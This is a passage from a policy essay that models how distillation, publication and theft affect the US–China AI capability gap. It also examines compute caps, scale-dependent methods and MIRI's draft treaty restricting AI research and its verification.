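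Closing a channel takes a long time to have its full effect. If δ falls from 0.10 to 0.05 when the gap is four months, the gap reaches 5.0 months after half a year, 5.8 after one year and 6.8 after two. Present measures of the lag can't reliably detect the one-month increase in the first half-year. The short delay at Z.ai is therefore weak evidence of what the American safeguards against distillation will eventually achieve.

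Chip controls act on a different term, the follower's own research speed. To widen the gap to eight months with δ still at 0.10, they would have to cut that speed from 0.6 to 0.2. They would achieve even less if the follower depended on the leader as much as Gan assumes. With an own speed of 0.2 and δ at 0.133, the gap settles at six months, and stopping the follower's own research would widen it only to 7.5 months.

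Secrecy can also slow the leader, because its own laboratories stop learning from one another. If closing channels halved δ to 0.05 but slowed the leader from 1.0 to 0.8, the gap would settle at 0.2/0.05, which is four months again, so the leader would be a fifth slower with no larger lead. The equation also leaves out what the leader learns from the follower. American start-ups, for example, have built on Moonshot's version of Muon. If that flow stopped too, v would fall further.

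The follower also slows down when the leader does, since there is less to copy. The AI Futures Project uses this point to argue for slowing American development even without a treaty. Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

### What diffusion does under a compute freeze

In the agreement Gan studies, both sides stop improving their AI while their computing power keeps growing. A compute cap would do the opposite. Suppose a cap gives both sides the same computing power, and that they then research at the same speed. In the simplified equation v and a cancel out, leaving

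dG/dt = −δG

The gap now halves every ln 2/δ months, which is 6.9 months if δ is 0.10 and 13.9 months if it is 0.05. A gap that starts at six months would shrink as follows:

| Time after the freeze | δ = 0.10 | δ = 0.05 | No diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 12 months | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 24 months | 0.5 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| 36 months | 0.2 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Diffusion therefore narrows the gap between the two sides, and closing channels preserves the leader's advantage. The leader would want to combine a freeze with secrecy, while the follower would want the channels kept open, because otherwise it would be agreeing to remain second.

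A cap that froze each side's existing stock of chips would not make the two sides equal. If the leader's speed fell to 0.5 and the follower's own speed to 0.3, with δ at 0.10, the gap would settle at two months of progress at the leader's earlier speed. At its new speed, the leader would take four months to make that much progress, so its lead in time would be the same as before the freeze.

### Whether δ stays the same

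The effect of closing one channel depends on what happens in the others. For example, a δ of 0.10 might consist of 0.04 from papers and code, 0.03 from model outputs, 0.02 from people and 0.01 from theft. If the leader blocks all use of its models' outputs, δ falls to 0.07 and the gap in the racing example grows from 4.0 to 5.7 months. But if the follower makes up half the loss through other channels, δ falls only to 0.085 and the gap grows to 4.7 months.

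Moonshot's reported switch to distilling Google's and Meta's models is an example of such substitution within one channel. There is less evidence of substitution between channels. The AI Futures Project notes that the value of keeping American algorithms unpublished depends on whether Chinese companies would steal them anyway. Channels can also depend on each other, so closing one can weaken another. For example, a laboratory that cannot hire anyone who has used a method may need months longer to use the published code.

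Part of δ may be impossible to remove, because a company that sells a better model reveals that its method works. If this alone contributed 0.03, closing every other channel would widen the gap to about 13 months but would not let it grow indefinitely.

Even without new restrictions, δ could fall as methods become more complex. If the next advances are mostly many small choices about data rather than one simple idea like the reward behind R1, copying will close a smaller share of the gap each month. AI agents might raise δ by turning papers into working software faster. No one has measured either effect reliably, so a forecast that keeps δ constant for several years is weak.

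### Methods that pay off only at large scale

The equation also treats a method as equally valuable to everyone who learns it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* considered whether some methods bring larger gains in larger training runs, but judged the effect negligible. Hans Gundlach and colleagues concluded from experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the effect is not negligible.

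The researchers trained small language models of three kinds: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without four later improvements, and an LSTM, an older type of network. The largest had 29 million weights. They measured how each kind's error fell as computing power rose, then compared how much computing power each needed to reach the same error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The two transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the four later changes were worth about as much in large runs as in small ones.

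Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023.

| Change | Estimated efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Does the gain depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Other changes | 2.6-fold | Hardly |
| All together | About 3,360-fold | |

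On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. They still accounted for most of it when the team varied the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's trends by 25% in either direction. The exact multiples are not very reliable, because they depend on a long extrapolation.

A later experiment supports part of this picture. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on different combinations of public model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. The newer datasets improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes only 3.7-fold. The two gains were largely independent, so a follower could benefit from a leaked recipe without having the leader's data. Patel and Han argue that research on models mattered mainly because it made much larger runs possible, by preventing failures that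 don't occur in small runs. They warn that their runs were too small to show this benefit, and that data quality might matter less in large models.

If many methods depend on scale, a follower with fewer chips gains less from each method it learns. Chip controls then reduce both δ and the follower's own research. A cap that gave both sides equal computing power would remove this handicap, so δ could rise and the gap could close faster than in the table.

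Chips also affect who can discover such methods. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing every proposed change to a model's initial training on a "ladder" of increasingly large models. For each size, the developers calculate how many times as much computing power the old method would have needed to reach the same result. If that ratio rises from 1.1 for the smallest model to 1.2 and then 1.4 for the next two, the change looks promising for the full run. A developer with fewer chips has to stop testing at smaller models. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might harm small models and help only large ones, so a limit on computing power could keep everyone from finding them.

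A freeze could therefore slow progress on both sides. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that better algorithms would keep raising capability even with training compute fixed, but it assumed that they help equally at every scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how much this assumption matters. In the usual model, capability equals algorithmic quality A multiplied by training compute T. In their extreme alternative it is

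C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further, to 20, adds nothing until T grows too. A freeze would then stop progress once algorithms caught up with the chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt this outcome. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because computing power was growing and such methods gave the best results. Under a long freeze, they would look for ways to get more from the runs they could still do, as university laboratories already do. A freeze at today's level would also leave the frontier laboratories with very large runs, so their current methods would remain useful. Progress would probably slow but continue.

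Slower research on both sides would not change how fast the gap halves, because the two speeds still cancel out, but it would make the remaining gap last longer. If both sides progressed at a third of their earlier speed, the follower would need 18 months of its own research to make the progress that used to take six. Closing each channel would then gain the leader more time than it does today.

### When AI systems do the research

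AI systems already do part of the research at frontier laboratories. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run its own models on coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI doubles both sides' own speeds in the racing example, to 2.0 and 1.2, and δ is 0.10, the gap settles at eight months of the leader's earlier progress, which is still four months at its new speed. If only the leader's speed doubles, because it keeps its best models for its own staff, the gap settles at 14 months of earlier progress, or seven months at the new speed.

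Access to models therefore matters more than the diffusion term alone suggests. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude for research as well as for training examples, so cutting off a company like Alibaba lowers both the follower's own research speed and δ. If that speed fell from 0.6 to 0.5 and δ from 0.10 to 0.08, the gap would grow from 4.0 to 6.3 months.

Under a freeze with equal chips, the leader's better models might also make its research faster than the follower's. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress would start to accelerate without extra staff or chips if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Below that threshold, the growing difficulty of finding improvements outweighs the help from better models, so a leader with the same staff and chips as its follower would progress more slowly than the follower, and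 the gap would shrink even if every channel were closed. Above it, the leader would pull away unless diffusion was strong enough to compensate.

The paper's rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. It relies on reports from Anthropic staff that Claude made them four times as productive, a figure the paper considers very likely too high. An experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, also suggests limits. METR had AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest for which Keller Jordan developed Muon. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run.

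Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless expect the gain per point to be rising. If each month of lead made the leader's research 2% faster than the follower's, the gap between two sides with equal chips would shrink at a rate of δ − 0.02 per month. It would halve in 8.7 months if δ were 0.10 and in 23 months if δ were 0.05. If the leader pushed δ below 0.02, the gap would grow.

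## Treaty proposals that would restrict AI research

A limit on chips leaves both powers free to improve their methods, so some proposals for an AI treaty would restrict research as well. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. It contains a draft treaty of 15 articles between the United States and China, which other countries could join. The researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction if companies built it with anything like present techniques. The treaty would stop its development until researchers knew how to make it safe, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues (2026) republished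 the proposal that July in the proceedings of a conference on AI safety and ethics, and still acknowledged that governments lack the political will to adopt it.

### What work the draft would ban

Article VIII would restrict research that materially advances progress towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This includes better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capability or dramatically reduce the computing power it needs. It also includes methods for training a model across many scattered sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Researchers could continue to work on applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate models, as long as the work did not improve AI's general abilities.

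A new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would decide what falls under these headings. Its research division, in which every member country would have a representative, would label each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. National authorities would monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to ban prohibited research and punish anyone who carried it out. No country could fund, host, teach or publish such work, or supply tools for it. If delay would be dangerous, the agency's head could change the boundaries at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

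The draft does not provide for withdrawing papers that are already public. Article VIII is aimed at improvements, so *Attention Is All You Need* would presumably stay online. It is less clear whether a professor could teach a recent, highly efficient training method, since the treaty forbids teaching prohibited research and the division would decide what that includes. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using model weights they have already downloaded, but they would limit how much further anyone could train those models.

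### How the ban joins a compute cap

The treaty would also limit the number of arithmetic operations that developers could use to train a model.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| Over 10^23, for further training of a finished model | Banned |
| Over 10^24 | Banned |

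Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so under the proposal a developer could not legally repeat it from scratch. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

The agency would keep a list of approved training methods. Before any run in the middle range, an American inspector and a Chinese inspector would check the code against the list, and either could refuse permission. A laboratory that had broken the treaty by secretly inventing a better optimiser would therefore have to break it again to use the optimiser in a large run.

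Scher and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on the compute cap alone. First, steady progress would force the cap down. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Home computers have roughly a tenth to a third of an H100's capacity, so the cap would have to cover them in three and a half to five years. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Second, they worry about sudden jumps, citing an estimate that the transformer alone brought roughly two years' worth of progress. Third, an entirely different approach to AI might need so few chips that the cap would hardly affect it.

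Barnett, one of the four, had already found evidence for this view. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated that half could have been developed with no more than eight H100 chips. That is a good argument for restricting research as well as chips, but it also means the restriction would be hard to enforce, because the draft leaves clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored.

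### The case for leaving ideas alone

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) considers what governments should do if AI progress comes to depend less on ever larger training runs. He writes that controlling new algorithms would let governments concentrate on developers and leave users alone. But he thinks such controls would not work for long, and cites DeepSeek's replication of o1 as evidence that researchers can reproduce an advance from very little information. He also thinks the controls would probably do more harm than good. Officials would struggle to know which ideas to control. If researchers had to register every possible breakthrough, they would lose time for an uncertain benefit, and the public would lose some of what AI could offer. Control over research would also be open to extreme abuse. Caputo would classify research only in extremely narrow and dangerous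 fields, and otherwise prefers to make companies more transparent and regulators more expert.

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that it is feasible here because few people can advance the frontier. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. As a precedent, they cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it. To limit the benefits lost, they would let people keep using existing models and would exempt specific applications. They concede that governments could misuse the power to track researchers, but consider the present course more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow legal powers, international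 control and transparency as safeguards.

Caputo's R1 example is a strong argument against relying on secrecy, but a weaker argument against banning the research than Caputo implies. OpenAI had hidden its method, but DeepSeek was free to look for it. The treaty would have made that search illegal, and training DeepSeek's base model would have exceeded the treaty's limit.

His doubt about which ideas to control is harder to answer. Article VIII refers to dramatic savings, but six methods that each improve efficiency by 20% together nearly triple it, which is a year's progress at the rate assumed in the treaty proposal. The accompanying commentary says the ban would have to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train, which is much broader than the article's wording. The exemption for applications is also risky. Google's researchers designed the transformer to translate languages,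 and DeepSeek introduced GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. An official who read either research proposal beforehand might well have exempted it. The agency would have to choose between missing important methods and banning much ordinary machine learning.

The proposal's answer to concerns about abuse will persuade mainly people who already expect superintelligence soon. China has reportedly begun to control foreign travel by some of its AI specialists, and a treaty that required governments to track these specialists' jobs would give it a respectable reason to go further. In the United States, a ban on publication would have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

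### A compute cap without a ban on ideas

In an earlier paper, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose that a single international institution should develop the most advanced AI while everyone else observes a moratorium. Member states would enforce the moratorium by limiting computing power, which AI needs whatever algorithm it uses.

The proposal would lower the limit as methods improve. At the same threefold annual rate, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 10^23 after two years and 10^22 after four. According to the proposal itself, such a limit may become unworkable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper to build. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly concludes that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop progress in language models. It adds that few governments try to monitor algorithmic research,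 because doing so is politically and practically difficult.

One advantage of leaving research unrestricted is that regulators can read about new methods, measure how fast they are improving, and lower a compute cap in time. If the research moves into secret laboratories, regulators may discover that the cap is too high only when someone trains a dangerous model under it.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make this openness compulsory. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause they would declare their chips, train models only in audited data centres and make their research transparent. If the transparency were complete, neither country could build up a hidden lead in methods, but inspectors would still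 have to look for secret projects to check that it was.

### What inspectors could find

Under a treaty, a country could promise not to publish certain methods, pursue them in secret, or collect a rival's. Some of these promises would be much easier to check than others.

| Promise | What could reveal a breach | What inspectors would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Not to publish | Searches of websites, journals and public code | Useful methods in papers on other subjects |
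| Not to pursue in secret | Interviews, job records, whistleblowers, checks on large training runs | A few loyal people with a small cluster |
| Not to collect a rival's methods | The victim's network logs, suspicious accounts | Ideas passed on in conversation |

Anyone with an internet connection could spot a paper that broke a treaty's publication ban, probably within days. By then readers would have copies, and no penalty could make the method secret again. The author might also be anonymous or live in a country outside the treaty. Once all laboratories had to stop publishing, the absence of papers would not show which of them were still doing the research. Georgy Flyorov could infer an American bomb project from missing fission papers because physicists had no other obvious reason to stop publishing them.

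Secret research is much harder to detect. Article IX would let American and Chinese officials interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, or who work on related ones, and keep track of their jobs. Auditors could work inside former AI laboratories and other high-risk organisations. These measures would probably expose a large project. *The Closing Window* argues that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers in secret because there are so few. But it also warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a state might keep its classified programmes closed even if it has nothing to hide.

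Interviews would produce many false alarms. Suppose officials interview 5,000 researchers, ten of whom belong to a secret project. If they come to suspect half of the project's members and 2% of everyone else, they will suspect five members and about 100 innocent people. The draft allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in any country, so officials could not follow up every suspicion with a visit. A researcher's own government may also oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, which would discourage researchers from revealing a secret project run by that government.

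A whistleblower can tell inspectors where to look. The draft would provide anonymous reporting channels, cancel confidentiality agreements that prevented reporting, and offer informants and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues considered rewards but noted that people might see these as paying citizens to betray their country. Larger projects are more likely to include somebody who will talk, but a team of five committed people may never produce an informant. Asylum also helps little if an informant's family cannot leave the country.

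Acting on a tip could also be difficult. Short-notice inspections under the draft would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the draft's inspection article, has a stronger rule. Its short-notice inspections go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against them, although no country requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

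Inspectors could learn less from compute records about the discovery of a method than about its use. A secret team could run its experiments on fewer than 16 chips, but a country that wanted to apply the results in a large model would need a monitored data centre, where inspectors would read the code. The agency would also test models from permitted runs. If they became more capable without using more computing power, somebody had probably improved the methods despite the ban. Neither check would catch a method that a country held back until it left the treaty. If the secret team had found a method that needed only a tenth of the computing power, the country could restart with the equivalent of ten times its declared chips. The draft requires a departing country to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters, but a country that had already cheated might do neither.

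AI systems that do research have made the problem worse since 2025. Scher and colleagues judged that year that existing models could not obviously contribute much to building superintelligence, so their proposal would let people keep running them. The frontier laboratories now use AI agents for a growing share of their research. *The Closing Window* warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI could automate the work. Five people with thousands of agents would not need to recruit anyone inspectors were watching. However, the agents would need many chips and could leave detailed records on monitored servers. To search those records, inspectors would also have to read requests from ordinary customers, including companies and government departments.

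The draft contains no general ban on collecting a rival's methods. It even protects some spying, because each country would use its own intelligence services to check on the others, with cyber operations permitted, and the others could not interfere. An American agent who broke into a Chinese laboratory's network to look for banned research would see the same files that a thief would want. The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking tried to distinguish theft from other spying by the spy's purpose, which the victim usually cannot observe. The victim also holds most of the evidence and may not want to reveal how it detected the intrusion.

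Inspections would themselves carry methods across borders. A developer in the middle range would have to show the agency all its training code and data, and the agency would pass whatever it learned to both Washington and Beijing. Inspectors could not take away files or storage devices, but they could remember an idea such as rewarding only correct final answers. Because training runs in this range would be limited to a list of approved methods, OpenAI would have to explain a secret method to an agency with Chinese members before using it in one. Scher and colleagues count the leaking of sensitive information among the treaty's drawbacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier research agenda, lists the protection of algorithmic secrets among the questions that a halt would raise.

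### What the leader and the follower want

Under a compute cap, the United States would want to ban publishing and distillation, because closed channels favor the leader. China, as the follower, would want open papers and access to American models. The dispute would continue in a different form under a treaty that stopped research on both sides.

Scher and colleagues say their plan would give up America's technological lead. It would give up the lead in methods, because American companies would have to disclose their secrets to the agency or stop using them in larger training runs. The lead in finished models could survive for years, because American companies could keep running their best models while the ceiling on training prevented Chinese companies from building anything to match them. A country four to eight months behind when the treaty took effect could stay that far behind. Both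 sides would also have a strong reason to train the largest model they could before signing.

A smaller gap also makes the treaty harder to police. In Gan's model, an agreement to pause holds only if each country has time to respond when the other secretly advances. If computing power kept growing during the pause, the time a follower needed to catch up would fall from 12 months at the start to 5.7 after two years, so monitoring would have to become stricter and more expensive. In Gan's main example, monitoring remains worth its cost to both countries for just under 19 months, while Plan A's pause would last 60. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin.

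These durations depend on values that Gan assumed for each government's gains and losses, but the direction of the effect is more reliable. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This is awkward for negotiators, because equal computing power would make a treaty fairer to China but riskier for the United States. Gan's monitoring cost also leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn secrets, which would make the leader less willing to let them in.

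The follower could ask for something in return for closing channels. For example, China might promise not to distil American models if guaranteed access to them, or accept a ban on publishing in exchange for more chips. Chips have the advantage that both sides can count them. A promise of access is worth less, because the leader could withdraw access in a crisis.

The two powers have a clearer common interest in keeping dangerous methods from third parties. Neither would want a terrorist group to have a cheap way to train a model that helps design biological weapons. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up within a couple of years. They compare their treaty to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states with nuclear weapons promised not to pass them on. As an early step, they suggest that Washington and Beijing agree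 on standards for open-weight models that could help with such weapons. This suggestion is close to the narrow exception Caputo would allow. Cooperation of this kind is most promising for weights and specialised data that are not yet public. Two governments could hardly keep a general training method from the rest of the world once thousands of engineers knew it.

Even this limited bargain would have a drawback for China. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing was courting the rest of the world with open-source AI when the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026. A rule that kept China's strongest open models from other countries would leave it with less to offer them.

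The talks have so far produced more modest results. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another meeting due by November, as reported by Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, according to Stan (2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but did not explain how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

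These steps resemble the first steps in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft. Washington and Beijing would start with a joint statement on forbidden uses of AI, then set up secure lines between officials and tell each other about large training runs. They would negotiate binding limits on training and research only after that, while testing ways to verify them. But *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises governments against smaller steps that let AI research continue for now. It warns that the danger may not become much clearer before it is too late to act.
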